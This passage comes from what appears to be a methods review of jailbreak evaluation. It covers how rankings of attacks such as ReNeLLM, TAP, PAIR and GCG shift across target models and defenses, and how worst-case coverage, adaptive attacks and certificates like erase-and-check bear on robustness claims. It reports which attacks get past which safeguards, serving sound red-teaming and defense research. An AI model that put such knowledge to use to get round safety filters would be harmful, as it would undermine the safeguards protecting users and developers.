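Chance also lowers Kendall's tau between two targets, even if each attack has the same true success rate on both. Suppose two attacks have true success rates near 50 percent that differ by six points. A test with 100 requests puts them in the right order about 80 percent of the time. Two such tests give the same order only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so if every pair of attacks were like this one, tau would average 0.36. With 400 requests per test, it would average 0.82.

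A low tau is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) compare rankings of AI models on two sets of questions. They first measure how well a benchmark's ranking agrees with the ranking on a random subset of its own questions, and attribute only the further drop in tau to a difference in what the two sets measure. A jailbreak leaderboard could get a similar baseline by testing one target twice with different requests.

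For He and colleagues' four methods, a rough calculation can replace the second test. If the measured success rates were the true ones, tau between two tests of the same target would average about 0.86. The actual average between different targets is 0.2, so the choice of 100 requests explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Tau also doesn't show which comparisons are reliable. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measure the smallest gap between two AI models at which a short test ranks them correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Ten questions selected from one benchmark gave a tau of 0.73 with the full ranking and ten from another gave 0.43, but the smallest reliable gap was six points for both. Reporting this gap would help readers of a jailbreak leaderboard more than a single correlation would.

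### Separating interaction from error

These calculations cover chance in the choice of requests. They leave out chance in the attack itself, which may find a good prompt in one run and miss it in the next. To separate this from a real attack-target interaction, researchers have to run each attack on each target more than once. With *r* numbering the runs, the earlier decomposition becomes

$$y_{atr} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_t + \gamma_{at} + \varepsilon_{atr}.$$

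The interaction γ<sub>*at*</sub> stays the same from run to run, while the error ε<sub>*atr*</sub> changes. Researchers can't separate the two with only one run of each attack on each target. If they do a second run, half the squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of the error. They can then subtract this from the combined variance of the interaction and error to estimate the variance of the interaction.

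The correction could be large. In the four-method table, interaction and error together have a standard deviation of 18 points. If the same attack on the same target typically varies by 5 points between runs, the interaction alone has a standard deviation of about 17 points. If it varies by 15 points, the figure falls to about 10. He and colleagues did not publish repeated runs, but variation between runs can be even larger than 15 points. It was 28 points for Yang and colleagues' modified GCG on Llama 3.

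Different kinds of repetition reduce different errors. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work this out for a score averaged over *n* test questions, with *m* responses to each and *K* judges drawn from a panel of *P*. With the subscripts renamed, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nm}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nmK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}.$$

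Adding questions shrinks every term except the last. If one judge is more lenient than the rest of the panel, a longer test measures that leniency more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

One remedy for relying on a single judge is to rotate several, so that each scores an equal share of the responses. This costs no more than using one judge. In a test of chat answers with five judges and five verdicts per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51 percent of the time. Rotation cut this to 20 percent and raised the rank correlation (tau) with the panel's ranking from 0.66 to 0.96. On a jailbreak leaderboard, the same judge should score every attempt at a given request, and the judges should rotate between requests. If they rotated between attempts, the most lenient judge would decide the result, because a request counts as broken once any attempt passes.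 Rotation cannot remove mistakes that the whole panel shares.

When some attack-target pairs have very few requests, a hierarchical model can make the estimates more stable. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes one in which each cell of a table has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The model pulls extreme results from small samples toward more typical values. Researchers still need repeated runs to distinguish an unusual target from an unusual run.

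### Which targets to average

An overall ranking also depends on which targets it includes. ReNeLLM leads TAP by 57.0 percent to 39.2 percent across all five targets, but only by 35.3 percent to 35.0 percent across the three closed models, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Almost all of its advantage comes from the two gpt-oss models, where ReNeLLM averages 89.5 percent and TAP averages 45.5 percent.

The near-tie between TAP and ReNeLLM depends on which measure is averaged. He and colleagues also had GPT-4o score responses from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. This score gives partial credit, while the success rate counts only responses that received the judge's top grade. On the three closed models, TAP scored 0.427 and ReNeLLM 0.329.

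The average can change even when the list of targets stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues report a mean success rate under keyword matching of 68.3 percent over their eight attacks. Including the plain requests as a ninth row lowers it to 62.1 percent. They conclude that anyone who publishes an average must say which cases it covers.

ReNeLLM's overall lead of 17.8 points is much more certain for these five targets than for language models in general. For these five, the standard error from the choice of requests is about 3 points. For language models in general, the only evidence is five gaps that range from −22 to +52. If the five targets were a random sample of models, the standard error would be 16 points, and the true average could easily favor TAP. Testing more requests on the same five models would barely reduce that uncertainty.

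Neuhof and Benjamini's method for predicting a rank on an untested task works equally well for an untested target. It collects the rank intervals from the tested targets and cuts off the most extreme ends. With five targets, it can guarantee at most about 62 percent coverage before the interval becomes trivial. Even at that level, the predicted rank on a sixth target is anywhere from first to fourth for ReNeLLM, CodeAttack and TAP, and from second to fourth for Best-of-N. A 90 percent guarantee, with the allowed error split evenly between the two steps, requires at least 39 targets, more than the 33 in HarmBench's first release.

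The guarantee also holds only if the new target comes from the same distribution as the old ones. New models often don't, because their developers may have trained them on the attacks that did well before.

### Choosing a summary for a purpose

The usual summaries measure different things. An average success rate estimates how often an attack works if every target counts equally. An average rank measures how consistently the attack beats other attacks, regardless of margin, and adding another attack to the comparison can change it. The lowest success rate shows how the attack does on its worst target. Counting the targets on which an attack passes a threshold, as Fang and colleagues do, measures how broadly it works.

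| Summary | ReNeLLM, five targets | TAP, five targets | ReNeLLM, closed targets | TAP, closed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 57.0% | 39.2% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| Average rank among four methods | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Lowest success rate | 21% | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| Targets with at least 50% success | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across all five targets, ReNeLLM beats TAP on every measure. Across the closed targets alone, TAP has the better average rank and ReNeLLM has the better worst case. The threshold for counting a target as successfully attacked also matters. If it is 40 percent instead of 50, the two attacks tie on the number of successes across all five targets, and TAP leads on the closed ones.

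A team that has time for only one attack on a new model has to predict which will work best. It can test its selection rule by leaving out each known target in turn, choosing the attack with the best average on the rest, and comparing that attack with the others on the target left out. In this experiment, this procedure selects ReNeLLM every time, which is the best of the four methods on three of the five targets but falls 19 points short of TAP on GPT-5 and 22 points short on Claude.

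Choosing an attack by its results on only the most similar targets does worse here. For each of the three closed models, the attack with the best average on the other two is not the most successful one. For Gemini, this rule picks TAP, which succeeds on 12 percent of requests, while ReNeLLM succeeds on 54 percent. Three cases are too few to show that similarity is useless, and "closed" is a crude measure of it. Comparing internal representations, as Angell and colleagues do, might work better, but outsiders can't do that with closed models.

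Choosing a set of attacks differs from choosing one, because the second attack should succeed where the first fails. CodeAttack has a higher average success rate than TAP, 43.4 percent to 39.2, but TAP adds more for a team that already runs ReNeLLM. If each target is scored by the higher of the two attacks' success rates, adding CodeAttack raises the average from 57.0 to 57.4 percent, while adding TAP raises it to 65.2. The real gains may be larger, because two attacks can break different requests on the same target. Union coverage would count those requests if it were measured across attacks instead of settings. A fair comparison would also give ReNeLLM alone the 40 calls that two attacks use together.

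To support a claim of scientific advance, researchers need to show not only a high average but also that a new idea caused the improvement and that the improvement extends beyond the targets used to design the attack. ReCode, He and colleagues' own attack, averages 81.0 percent over the five targets. It leads the best established method by 35 points on GPT-5, 26 on Gemini and 15 on gpt-oss-120b. It ties on gpt-oss-20b, and its three-point lead on Claude could easily be due to chance. The results on GPT-5 and Gemini are the most convincing because He and colleagues designed ReCode using a comparison that included both gpt-oss models but none of the three closed ones.

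Changing one component at a time helps identify what caused a gain. ReCode leaves out ReNeLLM's check on each rewritten prompt. Putting the check back lowers ReCode's average only from 81.0 to 77.6 percent but raises calls to the attacker model from 7 to 19 per request. The experiment is therefore good evidence that leaving out the check reduces calls, but weak evidence that it strengthens the attack.

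Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, doesn't always require ranking the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that it often serves as an existence proof. Each of the four established methods succeeded on at least 11 of the 100 requests on Claude, so any of them would have shown Claude's developers that the safeguards can fail. A developer who wants examples to fix can run several attacks and ignore how they rank. But nobody can run every attack with every setting, so developers need some idea of which are likely to work when deciding what to try first. Researchers who claim that a new attack beats an old one are also comparing methods.

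### What each remedy removes and costs

No single change to a leaderboard deals with every cause of unstable ranks.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every attack-target result | Averages that hide reversals | Almost none once the runs exist |
| Publish success at every budget | Rankings that depend on one chosen budget | Almost none if the largest budget has been run |
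| Hold targets out of development | Attacks fitted to familiar targets | Low, but the supply of fresh targets is limited |
| Tune every method equally on each target | Default settings that suit one target | High, since each setting needs its own runs |
| Check the judge on each attack-target pair | Judge errors that favor particular pairs | High, since people must label responses |

The first two are the obvious place to start. If an attack stops at its first success, recording how many calls it used lets one run of up to 100 calls also give the success rate at every smaller budget. These rates can mislead for methods that would plan their search differently with fewer calls. Full tables are easy to publish, but producing them takes many calls. In He and colleagues' 11-method comparison, the eight methods without fixed templates made about 377,000 calls to the five targets. Running everything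 three times would take more than a million calls.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that full evaluation is often infeasible and uses relations between models to predict which are vulnerable. Such predictions could help a benchmark allocate its model calls. They are least reliable for targets that behave unlike the others, and ranking reversals matter most for those targets.

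An attack can rank high because its inventors developed it on the same models used to rank it. Testing on held-out targets guards against this, provided the researchers fix the method and its settings before they see any results on those targets. A model released after the settings are fixed is ideal. Once the results are public, later researchers can develop attacks with that model in mind, so a leaderboard needs a steady supply of new models.

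Maple and colleagues note that papers introducing a new attack often compare it with only one configuration of each older attack. Trying the same number of settings for every method on each target would be fairer, but choosing the best setting reintroduces the winner's curse. If 36 settings all had a true success rate of 50 percent and independent errors, the best would appear to reach about 61 percent on 100 requests. Researchers should therefore tune on one set of requests and report results on another. The resulting ranking compares the attacks after tuning, and may differ from a ranking that uses the default settings in their released code.

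Checking the judge takes the most human work. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. For each combination, people have to label 100 failed responses to estimate a false positive rate of about 10 percent with a standard error of 3 points, and a similar number of successful ones to estimate the true positive rate. Testing 11 attacks on five targets would therefore take about 11,000 labels, more than the 6,642 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A team with less money could begin with the pairs of attacks whose order is in doubt. It should also save every response so that a new judge can score the same material, as Nguyen and colleagues advise. However, if an attack stopped because the first judge wrongly accepted a response, the saved responses can't show whether a later attempt would have succeeded.

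## What unstable rankings mean for claims that a defense is robust

A target model includes its safeguards, so adding a defense creates a new target and can reorder the attacks on it. The attack that worked best before the defense was added may fail afterward, while a weaker attack keeps most of its success rate. A developer who tests the defense only against that top attack can therefore greatly underestimate the remaining risk.

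### How defenses reorder attacks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 attacks on nine models. They then tested 16 of the attacks against eight defenses, first separately and then all together. The average success rates of six attacks, in percent, were:

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
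| LAA | 87 | 87 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| TAP | 65 | 65 | 59 | 38 | 19 |
| PAIR | 64 | 64 | 56 | 33 | 16 |
| DrAttack | 63 | 63 | 57 | 41 | 36 |
| AIM | 62 | 62 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| GCG | 57 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 2 |

LAA, which Xu and colleagues call LLM-Adaptive, uses random search to improve a hand-written template. AIM is a role-play template from the internet, and DrAttack replaces suspicious phrases with harmless-looking ones. GCG's averages cover only the five open models. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as GCG's strings of tokens. Prompt-Guard is Meta's small classifier for detecting jailbreak prompts.

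LAA has the highest success rate without a defense but fails completely against Prompt-Guard. It still ranks first against three of the eight defenses, while DrAttack ranks first against four and TAP against Prompt-Guard. Among the 12 attacks that ran on all nine models, Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without the perplexity filter is 0.94. It is only 0.13 for Prompt-Guard and 0.05 for all eight defenses together, so in those cases the original ranking is almost useless for predicting the new one.

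Chu and colleagues suggest that attacks built from hand-written templates are easy to stop because their prompts resemble one another. The results for Prompt-Guard fit this explanation. It cut the success rate of every such attack to 1 percent or less but only slightly reduced the success rates of PAIR, TAP and DrAttack, which write more varied and natural prompts.

The success rates may be misleading because they come from the request list that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Some of DrAttack's remaining 36 percent may be answers to questions that were never forbidden, and a filter that lets those through has not failed. The averages also don't show how each defense changed the ranking on any one model.

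Xu and colleagues give results for individual models. They tested five defenses on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 13 attacks from their main comparison. If an attack's success rate is α without a defense and α<sub>*d*</sub> with it, their defense success rate is

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_d = \alpha(1-\nu).$$

The defenses work at different points. SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, LlamaGuard filters prompts, and Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal representations. Aligner rewrites responses, and CircuitBreaker retrains the model. On Mistral, the formula gives these approximate success rates, in percent:

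| Attack | No defense | SelfReminder | LlamaGuard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 91 | 76 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| ReNeLLM | 91 | 57 | 37 | 1 | 62 | 29 |
| PAIR | 80 | 68 | 60 | 3 | 70 | 43 |
| ActorBreaker | 76 | 64 | 60 | 52 | 27 | 28 |

A team that tested LlamaGuard only against LLM-Adaptive would report that the defense stops nearly all jailbreaks, yet PAIR and ActorBreaker still succeed against it on about 60 percent of requests. LLM-Adaptive ranked first on Llama 3 without a defense, at 97 percent, but it stays first in only one of the ten combinations of model and defense, Mistral with SelfReminder.

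Averaging over attacks can hide the same problem. Hidden State Guard almost completely stops 11 of the 13 attacks on Mistral, which lowers the average success rate to about 7 percent, but the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker still succeeds 52 percent of the time.

### The worst case over a set of attacks

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that this attack didn't work with those settings and that number of attempts. If the judge makes no errors, test results therefore give a lower bound on how vulnerable the system is, and adding attacks to the test can raise that bound but not lower it.

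The tightest lower bound from a set of attacks comes from counting a request as broken if any of them succeeds on it. Let *s*<sub>*ai*</sub> be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *i* within its budget, and 0 otherwise. For a set of attacks *A* and *n* requests, the per-request worst case is

$$W(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}s_{ai}.$$

This is union coverage measured across attacks instead of settings. It can be much higher than the success rate of the best single attack, as in this invented example with ten requests:

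| Attack | Requests broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 30% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 30% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 9 | 90% |

Suppose a new defense stops attack A completely and has no effect on B and C. A test with A alone would show success falling from 40 percent to zero, but the worst case would fall only from 90 to 60 percent.

The worst case also depends on how much the attacks overlap. If B and C had broken only requests that A also broke, the worst case would have been 40 percent. In general, it is at least the highest single success rate and at most the sum of all the rates. If a leaderboard publishes only success rates, readers can't tell where in that range the worst case falls.

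Defenses can change order from one attack to another, just as attacks change order between targets. On Mistral, LlamaGuard does better than CircuitBreaker against LLM-Adaptive but worse against PAIR. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, recommends comparing defenses by their worst case on each input. Xu and colleagues' published totals put the worst case at no less than 60 percent with LlamaGuard and 43 percent with CircuitBreaker, but it could be as high as 100 percent with either. Determining which defense is better would require the results for individual requests.

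The set of attacks should include the plain request. On Llama 3.1, the attacks in Chu and colleagues' study succeeded 26 percent of the time on average, while the plain requests succeeded 39 percent. Judged by the average over attacks, the model would seem safer when attacked than when asked plainly. The worst-case success rate avoids this problem if the set includes the plain request, because it is then at least as high as the plain request's rate.

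A worst-case score still needs a stated budget. Thirteen attacks with 100 calls each can use 1,300 calls per request, and more calls also make false positives from the judge more likely. Two systems' scores are comparable only if the testers used the same attacks and budgets on both, or put equal effort into breaking each system.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many published defenses looked strong against one popular attack but failed against others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warned that no attack is universally strongest, because each one relies on assumptions about the model.

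A year later, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard set called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which follows the classifier's gradients. One version uses cross-entropy (CE) as its objective, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack makes random changes and uses no gradients.

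The results show how much the order of attacks can vary. The table gives the robust accuracy of three defenses, which is the percentage of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A lower number means a stronger attack.

| Defense | Auto-PGD (CE) | Auto-PGD (DLR) | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
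| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

A different attack is strongest on each defense. Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on the first defense and the strongest on the third, where FAB never succeeds. AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

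For these three defenses, the four attacks together do only slightly better than the strongest one alone. Most of the benefit of using several attacks comes from including at least one that works on the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also notes that the strongest attack on images often comes close to the worst case. Jailbreaks may overlap less in which requests they break, since even PAIR's three templates together broke many more requests to Mistral-7B than the best one did alone.

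AutoAttack also runs every attack with the same settings on every model, so researchers can't make their own defense look better by tuning the attacks badly. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, follows the same principle. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it lists more than 120 defenses with both their accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack was still a popular benchmark.

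### Attacks designed for the defense

Withstanding even a varied set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness if all of them are older than the defense. Their inventors tuned them to earlier targets, and the defense's developers may have had those attacks in mind. An adaptive attack avoids this problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. If the developers then change the defense, the attacker has to adapt the attack to the new version.

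For example, LAA failed completely against Prompt-Guard when tested as its inventors built it. The attack starts from a template, and the classifier recognizes prompts based on that template. Someone who knew about the classifier would look for a different starting point, and Chu and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work. Similarly, Xu and colleagues say that defenses that monitor internal representations still need testing against attacks designed to evade them.

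Designing a good adaptive attack is hard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses for image classifiers, even though the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks always need careful tuning to each defense. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for many of them.

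An unexpected rank reversal can help show where a defense is weak. On images, an attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should do better. When it does worse, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats this as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fits this pattern when it leads on the third defense in the table. ProAct has a comparable effect on jailbreaks, because its false signs of success disrupt the search but any prompt that worked before still works. If a defense stops PAIR and TAP but has little effect on fixed templates, testers should check whether it has only disrupted the search.

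The image precedent carries over only in part. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe several differences:

- An image attack usually has to stay within a fixed limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no agreed set of inputs to search.
- A wrong label is easy to recognize. Harm has no formal definition, so the score depends on a judge.
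- Automated attacks on images are better than people at finding the worst case, whereas people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do.

Reporting the worst case on each input, varying the attacks and designing new ones for each defense all remain useful. But a fixed set of automated jailbreaks is a weaker minimum test than AutoAttack, because it is more likely to miss the strongest attack. That difference may be shrinking, since Rando and colleagues rely on results from 2024 and the models that write attacks have improved greatly since then.

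Rando and colleagues also warn about defenses that resemble the judge. An output filter that works like the judge blocks exactly the responses that the judge would count as successes. The measured success rate can then be close to zero while harmful responses that both the filter and the judge miss still get through.

### What a certificate guarantees

A mathematical certificate proves that no change of a specified kind can get past the defense. Unlike passing a set of attacks, this covers attacks of that kind that nobody has invented yet, so the proof holds regardless of how attacks rank.

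Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first defense with such a guarantee for harmful prompts, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. In its simplest version, the defense runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to *d* tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

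Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request and *d* is 20. One of the 20 shortened versions is missing exactly those 15 tokens, so it is the original request. If the filter flags the original request, the defense rejects the attacker's prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are.

Let *F*(*P*) be 1 if the filter flags a request *P*, and let *E*(*P* + *S*) be 1 if erase-and-check rejects that request with suffix *S*. For requests from a distribution *H*,

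$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[E(P+S)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[F(P)]\qquad\text{for every } S \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

The defense therefore detects requests modified by an attack at least as often as the filter detects unmodified ones. Kumar and colleagues could calculate the guaranteed detection rate without running any attack. On requests from AdvBench, this guaranteed rate was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with a small classifier trained for the task.

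The guarantee also extends to text inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 40-token prompt with at most three added tokens, the defense has to check three shortened versions if the added tokens are all at the end, 117 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and 10,700 if they can be scattered. Allowing six scattered tokens raises the number to about 4.6 million. In the experiments, the small classifier took an average of 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. Each extra version also adds a chance that the filter will flag a harmless prompt by mistake, though 97 to 98 percent of safe prompts passed when the defense removed up to 20 tokens from the end.

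Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword or encode the request, because removing tokens from their prompts doesn't recover the original request. It therefore doesn't apply to most of the strongest methods on recent leaderboards, including ReNeLLM, PAIR and TAP. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, erase-and-check lowered DrAttack's average success rate only from 63 to 58 percent and had no effect on attacks that translate requests into Zulu.

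More surprisingly, GCG's success rate fell only from 57 to 46 percent, even though GCG adds a suffix, the kind of change the guarantee covers. This is consistent with the theorem, because some suffixes may have been longer than the defense's limit. The filter may also have failed to flag many of the plain requests, which came from a different list than AdvBench and were often not clearly harmful. A certificate that depends on a filter's accuracy on one list of requests can be much weaker on another.

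Randomized smoothing can also provide certificates. For images, the defense adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority answer, which makes it possible to prove that a small enough change to the input can't alter the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because text consists of separate symbols and one can't add a little noise to a symbol.

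SmoothLLM randomly changes some of the characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken. Its certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed, an assumption stated formally in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), using GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell as more characters changed but did not drop to zero.

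They therefore allow a suffix to succeed with probability up to ε after *k* or more changes. Let *X* be the number of changed characters that fall within the suffix. The probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model is then at least

$$\alpha_{\text{lower}} = (1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k].$$

In one of their examples, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters at random. For GCG on Llama 2, they estimate that ε is at most 0.05 when *k* is 6. At least six changes fall within the suffix about 98 percent of the time, so each copy blocks the attack at least 93 percent of the time. A majority vote over three copies raises this to about 98.5 percent.

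Unlike the guarantee for erase-and-check, this one depends on the attack. The values of *k* and ε come from running GCG on a particular model, and PAIR needs a larger *k* for the same ε because its prompts still work after more changes. If an attack still worked in more than half of the changed copies, the majority vote would usually be wrong. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes. The result is better described as a prediction about a known attack than as a guarantee against unknown ones.

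*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to any smoothing defense and reports success against both established and adaptive attacks. Any certificate for such a defense still needs a precise description of the changes it covers, and nobody has found one that includes all the ways to reword a request.

### What benchmarks and certifiers can justifiably claim

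MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the AILuminate safety benchmarks. Its jailbreak benchmark runs the same 11 undisclosed attacks on every model. Keeping the attacks secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which kinds of attack are missing. The published averages don't show whether a defense that stops ten of the attacks fails against the eleventh. MLCommons could publish each model's score against the attack that works best on it, without naming the attack.

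The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards begin with the threat instead of a list of attacks. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, then gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient and plans how to reassess them after release. This approach allows adaptive attacks, but it makes systems harder to compare because one testing team may have more skill or time than another.

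Evaluators can combine the two approaches. A fixed set of attacks lets them compare systems and catch weak defenses with little effort. They can then use an adaptive evaluation to look for weaknesses particular to the system. As on RobustBench, a certifier could publish both results and update the adaptive one whenever someone finds a better attack.

Suppose a certifier runs 13 attacks on 200 requests and none succeeds. If the requests were a random sample from a defined population, the certifier could say with 95 percent confidence that this set of attacks would succeed on fewer than 1.5 percent of requests in that population. That limit does not apply to a fourteenth attack, however many requests the certifier adds, so the certifier could not justify calling the system "98.5 percent robust to jailbreaks."

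A justified claim that a defense is robust would specify the system version, its safeguards, the attacks and their budgets, the list of requests and the judge's error rates. It would include the worst-case result across all the attacks and how much time people spent designing attacks for this particular defense. If a certificate exists, the claim would also specify which changes to the prompt the certificate covers and how accurate the filter was on which requests.

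The statement would also need a date and a rule for when it expires. Companies can update closed models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, and even a changed filter or system prompt creates a new target. The certifier would then have to repeat every attack, including those that failed before, because the update may have changed how they rank.
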